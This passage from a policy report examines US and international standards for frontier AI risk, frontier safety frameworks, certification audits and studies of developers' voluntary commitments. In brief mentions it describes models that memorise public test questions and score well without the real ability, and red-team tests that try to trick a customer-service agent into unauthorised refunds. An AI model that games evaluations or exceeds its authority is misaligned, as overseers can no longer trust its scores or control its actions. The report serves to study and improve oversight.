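The Frontier Model Forum (2025) agreed with much of the outline but thought it understated how much harder it is to decide what to test in a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list all the model's abilities and risks in advance. By contrast, an AI system that detects pneumonia in X-rays takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer. Its developer cannot prove that it is always right, but can say in advance what it should do and how it might fail.

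The Forum asked NIST to put separate guidance for these models in an appendix. It proposed drawing on practices from frontier safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they find, measure and limit severe risks. These practices include testing whether a model can help with the hardest steps of a harmful task, simulating whole attacks, and bringing in outside assessors. The Forum also wanted NIST to distinguish a model from the finished system around it, since a company may add filters that make the system behave differently from the model.

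The Forum's technical point is sound and applies to any frontier standard, but its remedy needs more caution because its members developed many of the practices it recommended. An appendix based on those practices could define good practice as what leading companies already do. NIST could reduce that risk by asking for evidence that each practice detects danger and by consulting biologists and security researchers outside the companies.

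No later draft has addressed the objection. In the talk, Schlenoff described the TEVV text as one of two zero drafts that NIST had released, but NIST's project website still listed it as an outline on 14 August 2026. According to the scope on the website, the draft will not focus on specific methods. The scope does not mention separate guidance for general-purpose models.

NIST has meanwhile started a separate project on evaluation. Its initial draft from August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives. It covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of AI. Hospitals and banks could find the method useful because they know what they want from a system, but a frontier developer would still have to work out which dangerous abilities to look for.

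### Agents

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make the problem harder because they take actions as well as answer questions. According to Schlenoff, no consensus standards for agents existed by mid-2026. CAISI had launched a programme on 17 February to encourage their development.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work. NIST will support industry's work on standards and American leadership in international committees. It will encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to connect to software and to each other. It will also fund or conduct research on the security and identity of agents.

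An AI agent that books travel for an employee may need access to a calendar and a company credit card, but not to the payroll. If it passes part of the job to a second agent, the company must be able to tell whom that agent is acting for and which permissions it has inherited. NIST received more than 600 emails about its February concept paper on agent identity. Many respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols, and some wanted help with agents that work across company boundaries. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with sample designs.

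Standards for agents may spread faster than standards for risk management because companies have a commercial reason to adopt them, since an agent that cannot connect to other companies' software is less useful. But a protocol that lets agents connect safely addresses only part of the risk. It can stop an agent from reading payroll records without permission, but it does not test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

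### The consortium and SC 42

NIST gets much of its outside technical help from a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and non-profits. In May 2026 it renamed this group from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. Safety work continues under the new name. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists six task groups, including ones on chemical and biological security, evaluation methods and the TEVV zero draft.

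Consortium members sign a research agreement with NIST, which accepts qualified applicants in the order they apply. This is a sensible way to gather expertise, but it does not balance producers against users or the public as ANSI requires of a consensus body. The consortium can still affect a standard by helping to write the zero draft it starts from. If industry dominated that stage, a balanced committee would begin with a text that industry had largely shaped.

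NIST also contributes to more than a dozen of SC 42's projects, including guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001 and a way to describe what AI systems can do. It is the editor of the proposed common format for reporting AI incidents.

A shared format for incident reports would help because nobody can count or compare incidents that each company describes differently. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the resulting priorities, which include better preparation by model developers, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying whether the developer, the company deploying the model or the user should respond. A shared format will be of limited use until someone settles who should respond.

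### Which topics are ready for standards

The table gives more detail on NIST's ranking of topics by their readiness for standards work.

| NIST's assessment | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; TEVV methods and metrics; security and privacy; transparency between the organizations that build and use AI |
| Needed, but more scientific work first | Energy use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing and evaluation |
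| Needed, but foundational research first | Interpretability and explainability, meaning ways to understand how a model works and why it gave an answer; the design of systems that help people make decisions |

Committees can agree on what to call an attack on an AI system before anyone knows how to stop it. In November 2026, NIST released a draft vocabulary of these attacks and the defences against them, with a new index for attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). NIST intends the terms to inform later standards.

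The entry for TEVV is harder to accept, because NIST declined to specify methods in its own outline, saying the field was "developing too rapidly". The likely explanation is that the table covers every kind of AI. For a system that reads X-rays, each image in the test set has a known diagnosis, so a committee can agree on how to calculate the error rate. SC 42 has a project on such metrics. But there is no comparable set of known answers for testing whether a chatbot would enable a novice to make a pathogen.

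In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), NIST's AI standards lead, Jesse Dunietz, said that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate even older AI systems. Most tests of frontier models' dangerous capabilities therefore do not seem ready to be standardized, though a committee could already standardize how developers describe and report them.

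Once a test dataset's questions are public, a model may learn them in training and score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that NIST launched in July 2026 to grade models in selected areas on data they cannot get elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret makes the scores more trustworthy, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions are good.

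Conformity assessment needs more work, which seriously limits a frontier standard. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and recorded the results honestly. To certify that the model is safe enough, the auditor would also need to know that the tests detect the dangers they are meant to, and what score is too high.

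## The proposed American standard for frontier AI risk

INCITS began work on a frontier AI standard in 2026, before researchers had settled which tests detect dangerous capabilities or what score is too high. The project, INCITS 594202x, is titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. When ANSI invited people to join in June, it said the framework would cover every stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and it gave advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of the risks. Faults that frontier models share with older systems, such as bias in lending decisions, are probably out of scope because they are not unique to frontier AI.

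### What INCITS has approved

INCITS had in all likelihood approved only the project to develop a framework, although two of ANSI's pages about its July 2026 summit refer to a "newly approved framework". On 16 June ANSI wrote that the group "will develop" the framework. Six days later, in a preview of the summit, ANSI (2026) called it newly approved. The shortest public review of an American National Standard takes 30 days, so nobody could have written and approved a text in between.

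The project's number supports this reading. In ANSI's weekly bulletin, a proposed standard has "202x" where the year will go, and an approved one has the year itself. For example, the issue of 26 June lists a planned revision of a laser protection standard as Z136.7-202x and the existing edition as Z136.7-2025.

The project was at the drafting stage last summer, and no draft appears to have reached public review by early December. Outsiders cannot see the text until public review begins. If the committee needs three years, ISO's usual estimate for its own standards, the standard will appear in 2029.

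ANSI did not say in its announcements who proposed the project. The most visible outside supporter is the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit that leading developers founded. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard in the June invitation alongside Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS AI committee. Meserole also moderated the summit's panel on the subject in Denver on 29 July. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Forum had a large part in starting the work.

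The other panellists were Jesse Dunietz of NIST, Kim Lucy of Microsoft and Deepika Raman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. In the agenda, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), ANSI described the framework as drawing on risk management processes that leading developers have published.

ANSI summarized the morning's discussions in *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). Speakers considered how developers could use capability thresholds and threat models in place of accident data that does not yet exist. They also discussed how abstract a standard should be to last, and how to assess conformity when a system keeps changing through updates and retraining. According to ANSI, much of the work is adding AI to the risk procedures that organizations already use. ANSI reported no decisions on these matters.

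Other groups besides INCITS are working on such texts. In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called it a path toward a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but one that left questions unanswered. The same month, Britain's government testing body announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. The INCITS committee could borrow from both efforts, but developers may have already settled on another text by the time it finishes.

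### The ISO standards

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk that applies to mines and banks as well as software companies. An organization that follows it first describes its circumstances and sets what ISO calls "risk criteria" for judging which risks are acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, and compares the results with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the organization can remove the source, make the event less likely or limit the damage. It monitors the result and repeats the process as circumstances change.

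ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organization's own. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The medical definition would suit a frontier standard better, because under the general one a company could in principle count an attack on an unrelated hospital only to the extent that it affected the company's own objectives.

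ISO/IEC 23894 applies the method of ISO 31000 to AI. It covers sources of risk particular to AI, such as faults in training data, and explains how to fit risk management into system development. INCITS (2023) adopted it without changes as an American standard. Both ISO standards contain advice ("should") and no requirements ("shall"), so a company can follow them but has no fixed list of duties to meet.

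ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that a company can be certified as meeting. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its AI risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality and incident reporting. The company must compare its own measures with this list and explain why it left out any control.

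These are sensible duties that any well-run frontier developer would take on. But the company sets its own limits, as it does under NIST's framework, and none of the three standards caps an AI model's capabilities.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are policies that AI developers publish for severe risks. The first appeared in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, published a primer on the idea. The Forum explained that many developers already had policies for a broad range of AI risks, but that conventional methods might be inadequate for the most severe ones, some of which had not yet emerged. Twelve companies published frameworks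 after governments and developers endorsed the approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The developer first chooses its risk domains, which usually include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each domain, it writes threat models, which describe how a particular kind of person could use the AI model to cause a disaster. A threat model for biology might involve a graduate student who can obtain a virus's genetic sequence but cannot get the virus to grow.

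The capability threshold is the ability that would remove this obstacle, in this case reliable help with the laboratory work. The developer tests whether its model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must add safeguards, which are of two main types. Deployment safeguards, such as filters on questions about viruses, limit what users can get from the model. Security safeguards make it harder for a thief to copy the model and run it without the filters.

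A framework also sets out who judges the test results and who can approve a release. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) describes how these arrangements differed between companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether some measures were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board. OpenAI gave an internal Safety Advisory Group a central role and had a board committee oversee the work. Companies revise these arrangements often, so the details may have changed.

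### Where each approach is stronger

Ziosi and colleagues wrote their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, but did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail. The table gives their main findings.

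| Stage | Strength of the international standards | Strength of the developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Separate the managers who handle risk from the body that oversees them; call for adequate resources | Name the officer or group that decides; often include channels for reporting breaches |
| Setting limits | Ask how the organization will measure likelihood and consequences, and how risks combine | Set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities |
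| Finding risks | Call for a broad search that takes account of gaps in knowledge | Name specific catastrophic risks |
| Analysis | Combine several methods and check whether existing controls work | Test the model itself; some use early warning signs to trigger deeper tests |
| Decision | Compare the risk before and after safeguards | Tie results to actions, such as withholding a release |

The frameworks have two clear advantages over general risk management standards. Several developers provide for both outside testing and the reporting of serious incidents, while the general standards rarely feature outside testing and do not explicitly address incident reporting. The INCITS committee would need to say who should receive incident reports. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a NIST workshop in May, describes incident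 reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body, and information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. A developer that only shared information could leave the government uninformed about a serious failure.

The frameworks are weaker at finding unfamiliar dangers, because most of them begin with a fixed list of risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it can exclude a serious danger that nobody has found a way to measure. Meta used similar criteria without that requirement.

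The largest gap is between a capability threshold and the risk it is supposed to represent. In an invented example, 50 groups a year try to shut down a hospital's computers and 2% succeed, which makes one successful attack a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 10%, there will be five. If it also makes attacks so easy that 200 groups try, there will be 20. A test of the model's hacking ability helps to estimate the rise from 2% to 10%, but not how many groups will attack or how much damage they will do.

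The developer needs a threat model to fill in those missing quantities. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose their threat models, seldom justify their choice of threshold and generally do not connect thresholds to likelihood and severity. It is also unclear whether a "high" rating for cyberattacks represents the same level of risk as a "high" rating for biology. The memo compares only published documents, so developers may have worked this out internally, but an outsider cannot tell whether they have.

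Aviation regulators set a more complete limit, accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have long records of how parts fail, and because those failures are not deliberate. Frontier AI has no such record, and attackers deliberately look for ways around its safeguards. Thresholds and threat models are a reasonable substitute for now, provided that developers show the reasoning that connects them to harm.

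### An illustration: a cyber capability threshold

Suppose a developer has trained a model that might be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

A developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 assesses this danger against its own criteria, chooses a response and records its reasons. It repeats the assessment at planned intervals or when the system changes significantly. An auditor can ask for the records and interview the people responsible. But the standard does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer with a very permissive limit could still meet the requirements. For example, it could decide that cyber risk is acceptable unless the model can disable a national power grid.

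The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much more specific. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the higher "critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development.

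This is a real commitment about a recognizable danger, but words such as "reasonably" and "sufficiently" make it hard to audit. Two competent security experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI's own leaders make that decision.

A clause that an auditor could check might read as follows. The wording is invented and does not come from an INCITS draft.

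> The developer shall give the model 60 attempts to take control of simulated company networks that meet the specification in Annex A. Each attempt shall use the developer's strongest agent software, a computing budget of at least $1,000 and a version of the model that does not refuse the task. If any attempt succeeds, the developer shall not let anyone outside the testing team use the model until an independent assessor reports that the model's safeguards meet Annex B. The developer shall keep full records of every attempt for five years.

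The purpose of making 60 attempts is to reduce the chance of missing an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20 on average, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 60 is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or a little under 5%. With only 20 attempts, the chance of missing the ability would be about 36%.

An auditor could count the attempts, compare the networks with the specification and check the spending. A developer might still object that one lucky success against a network with no human defenders is a poor reason to delay a release. A security researcher might answer that a hostile government would spend far more than $1,000. The auditor could not settle that argument by inspecting records, so the committee would have to settle it in advance with the limited evidence it has.

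The committee could take some of its wording from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which contains sample text for an imaginary developer. METR drew the text mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and released it into the public domain, so INCITS is free to adapt it.

### Specific tests or general duties

Standards writers distinguish performance requirements from process requirements. A performance requirement, such as the leakage limit for bathroom sockets, specifies a result and allows any method of achieving it. A process requirement, such as an annual risk assessment, specifies what an organization must do without requiring a particular result.

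Performance requirements are usually preferable when someone can measure the result that matters. For frontier AI, that result is the harm a model causes or makes more likely, and nobody can yet measure it well. The invented clause uses success on simulated networks as a substitute. This measure may soon be out of date, because within a year or two every new model might pass the test, or attackers might have moved to methods that the simulated networks do not include.

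General duties last longer but are easy to satisfy with poor work. If the standard only required a developer to "assess cyber risk using appropriate methods", the developer could ask its model 100 multiple-choice questions about network security, record the score and declare the risk acceptable. A better auditor might challenge the choice of method but would find little support in the text.

General duties can also become outdated. A duty to test the model before release misses dangers that arise earlier, as when a company's own staff use a powerful model that the public has not seen. The British AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks were now emerging during development. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal from the non-profit SaferAI, recommends risk management work before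 the final training run, partly because that reduces the burden later. The INCITS project is meant to cover the full cycle of risk management, which gives the committee room to include this earlier work.

The committee could put the lasting duties in the standard and the tests in a separate document. This is a common arrangement, but someone has to maintain that document. If INCITS balloted every change to it, much of the delay would return. If NIST or its testing centre wrote it, updates could come faster, but a federal agency would control the most important part of a consensus standard. If each developer chose its own tests, the standard would again impose only general duties.

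A default rule would help more. It would require a developer to apply the safeguards unless it can show that its model lacks the dangerous ability. When a test becomes too easy to show this, the developer has to find a harder test or add the safeguards, and nobody needs to rewrite the standard. Anthropic's 2025 framework contained a milder version, in which the company could carry out further assessment if it could not show that the risk was below a threshold. However, somebody must judge whether the developer's evidence is convincing, and the rule is much weaker if that person works for the developer.

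The standard could also require developers to explain their thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend. A company would state which threat model it used, why it chose that level of capability, and how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It could show dangerous details only to an assessor. This would not guarantee a good threshold, but it would make a weak one harder to defend. Combining a default rule with published reasons and an independent assessor seems most promising, because no part relies on a test that will soon be outdated.

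Developers update models frequently and cannot repeat every test after each small change. The medical device standard ISO 14971 has a workable rule for this. A manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. Some AI developers already decide which tests to run by comparing a new model with earlier ones, though Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether these developers examine the differences as carefully. A frontier standard could require developers to make this systematic comparison and keep the analysis for an auditor.

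### The developers' part in writing it

The standard would apply to companies like those in the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined after its founding. ANSI's balance rules apply to votes, so producers could still supply most of the starting text, as they could with a zero draft.

There is a good case for relying on what these companies know. They test models months before anyone else sees them, and they know which safeguards failed and how much the tests cost to run. They also see attempts at misuse in their records. Committee members without this knowledge could easily write a test that every model passes, or one that no company can carry out. The developers' frameworks are also the only detailed attempts to manage these risks that companies have put into practice, so ignoring them would mean starting again from ISO 31000.

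The same companies would bear the cost of a strict standard, so they have reason to prefer thresholds that their current models do not cross and safeguards that they already have. They need not be acting in bad faith. A company that has spent two years building a testing method will tend to think it is a good one, and few other participants will have the data to dispute that.

Gaps in the frameworks could therefore pass into the standard unintentionally. Most of the five frameworks in the Oxford memo were unclear about the resources behind risk management, and the companies kept discretion over how much to disclose. These gaps could also have effects beyond the standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, and California already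 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks.

When INCITS releases a draft for public review, readers will be able to compare it with the members' own policies and check whether it includes reasons for each threshold, fixed conditions that trigger outside testing, and an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. If these are missing, the standard will mostly describe what the leading developers already do. It could still bring other companies up to the same level, but it would require little more of the companies with the most capable models.

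## How compliance is checked, and the record of AI developers so far

A developer can declare that it follows a standard, or pay an outside body to check and issue a certificate. The best-known certificate in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard.

### From accreditation body to certificate

Certification is an outside body's statement that an organization or product meets a standard, and accreditation is that body's approval to act as a certifier. In the United States, ANAB accredits certifiers by reviewing their procedures, checking that their auditors are qualified and watching some auditors at work. The certifier then audits the company and decides whether to issue a certificate. Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, which generally recognize one another's work.

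A company chooses and pays its own certifier, so a lenient auditor could win business. Accreditation is the main protection against this. ANAB can suspend a certifier that does poor work, and the international rules for certifiers forbid them to advise a company on a system they will audit. But a company can still hire an unaccredited certifier, so customers have reason to ask who accredited the certifier.

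ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for these certifiers, covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. ISO/IEC 42007 will guide people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. SC 42 was still working on such schemes in March 2026, so there was no finished international guide to certifying an AI system rather than the organization behind it.

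### What the auditor examines

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessments, and list of the controls it has adopted or left out. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents say. The company has to deal with any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

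Suppose a developer's own rules require a biologist to sign an impact assessment before every release. The auditor picks five of last year's 40 releases and asks for the signed assessments. The auditor records a failure if one is missing, but doesn't check whether the biologist was right about what the model could do with a virus. Sampling also lets some failures through. If staff skipped the signature on four of the 40 releases, an auditor who drew five at random would miss all four 57% of the time.

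### Certificates at AI companies

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it called independent validation of its framework for handling AI risks. Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that connects its models to other companies' software. A separate page covers its consumer products.

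AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services. One, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to large models from several companies, but another only extracts text from documents and a third only turns speech into text. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Microsoft and Google have also announced certificates for some of their AI products.

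AWS and Anthropic obtained their certificates before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, so their certifiers did not yet have a finished international standard on auditing AI management to work from. A certificate may cover the service that a customer buys but not the research group training the next model, where some of the most serious risks from frontier AI arise.

Even an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a broad scope is not a judgment about any particular model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's certificate was then 15 months old. If the company assessed the danger under its own procedures and recorded its decision, an auditor could properly leave the certificate in place. The auditor would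 not have to decide whether anyone outside Anthropic should have access to the model.

### STAR for AI and AIUC-1

STAR for AI is a private scheme run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that keeps a public registry of companies' security assessments. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about its AI controls. At the second, it also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* refers to that standard. The registry makes companies easier to compare, but a certificate and a registry entry are not necessarily two independent checks, since the entry may rest on the certificate.

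The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents, wrote AIUC-1 for the agents that businesses deploy. AIUC-1 is more technical, and requires regular testing of the agent as well as a review of policies. For example, a tester might try to trick a customer service agent into paying refunds it has no authority to give. This comes closer to assessing a particular system than anything in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But a single company wrote AIUC-1, and the standard has not been through ANSI's consensus process.

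The case for involving insurers is that they lose money when an audit is wrong. Trout, who works for the underwriting company, and colleagues want insurers to ask which audits a client has passed and to use test results when setting prices. They argue that past claims are a poor guide because agents' abilities change within months. The argument is good, although the company stands to profit if insurers accept it.

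Insurers do not seem to be checking very closely yet. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so they do not prove that the underwriters were wrong, but the difference is large. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that the society-wide risks a frontier standard is supposed to address, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, would need specially designed institutions and perhaps government support.

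### Adoption, conformity and harm

A count of certificates is easy to produce but does not measure safety. Suppose eight of ten developers announce that they follow a standard for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The adoption rate is 80%. Auditors then visit all eight and find that five meet every requirement, so only half of the ten developers conform to the standard. Neither figure shows whether thieves steal fewer models. If the standard concentrates on outside hackers and most thieves are employees, all ten developers could conform and the number of thefts might not change. Thefts could also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a police operation.

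Most of the evidence is about adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organizations were adopting policies on responsible AI, but that this work was uneven and lagged behind the deployment of AI. A policy may not change what engineers do, so even rapid adoption would not show that AI had become safer.

Researchers have looked more closely at frontier developers, but they have studied pledges and company policies rather than a consensus standard for frontier AI, because no such standard exists yet. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about how developers would treat such a standard.

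### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on safety. No one was assigned to monitor whether they kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

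The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the testing centre then called the US AI Safety Institute. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

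A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company that described its defences against theft in full would help thieves. Some of the companies also do little model development of their own. Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models and mostly met the indicators automatically. The average among the eight that did was 84%.

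The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This could mean that they took the commitments more seriously, or that large developers publish more. The study cannot show whether any company behaved differently because of its pledge, since it has no evidence of what the company would have done otherwise.

For standards writers, the most useful finding from Wang and colleagues is that vague wording was a main reason the two scorers disagreed. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, for example, but the promise did not define what that involved. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough and require companies to publish it. A standard can do this better than a political pledge, but only if the committee writing it agrees to be specific.

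### Scores for frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a developer finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

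Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. No company scored more than 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not listed in advance, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has broken its commitments.

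These marks are low partly because the criteria were demanding. SaferAI took them from its own proposal for frontier AI, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. It disclosed this, but its involvement is still a reason for caution about the ranking.

The companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying one another, a result that does not depend on the comparison with nuclear power. A developer that adopted the best provision from among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For the organization of responsibility alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. A consensus standard might be good at spreading such provisions, since at least one developer has already accepted each of them.

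SaferAI scored what companies had written, not what they did. A developer could earn marks for a threshold that was far too high, or for commitments it did not follow. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the report known as a model card, although the company's framework promised to share evaluation results.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares the index's separate grades for safety frameworks with SaferAI's scores for the five companies that appear in both studies.

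| Company | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The order is similar, but the two studies are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part of the index, although the institute's reviewers decided the grades and could weight the indicators as they liked. That discretion, and changes some companies made to their frameworks between the studies, partly explain how a framework with about a third of the available marks in one study could earn a B- in the other. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its December scores are no longer the latest.

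The index has other limitations. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. This objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

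The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most cautious judgement and draws on a wider range of views, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. It calls safety frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use at AI companies but describes their effectiveness as uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standardized external audits.

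Bengio and colleagues also reported some evidence that frameworks affect what companies do. In 2025 several developers added stronger safeguards as a precaution after a new model set off an early warning, or after they could not rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold. This is better evidence than a high score for a written framework, because the companies took costly steps that their frameworks called for. It does not show that the safeguards prevented any harm, and the companies might have added them without the frameworks.

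### Anthropic's pause commitment

A developer that writes its own policy can change it without any outsider's agreement. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3, released in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the decision. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

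There is a serious argument for such a change. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a developer with weaker safeguards. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to revise it. People who had relied on Anthropic's earlier promise had no vote on the new version and no right of appeal. Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest institutional design. Although the ratings are one researcher's, this one is hard to disagree with.

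No single company could rewrite an American National Standard in this way, because a change would need the consensus body's votes and another public review. This would stop one company's managers from weakening a pause requirement on their own, but several developers under the same commercial pressure could still vote together to weaken it.

However, any company could stop following the standard. It would lose its certificate if it had one, and customers might notice, but the standards developer could not make it pause. A company could also keep its certificate if the standard did not cover the promise it had dropped. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lets each company set its own limits on risk, so Anthropic could give up its pause commitment and still conform. Certification would make a difference here only if a frontier standard itself required a pause. The developers on the committee would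 have to accept that requirement, although four of them have recently weakened such commitments in their own policies.

### How to find out whether a standard works

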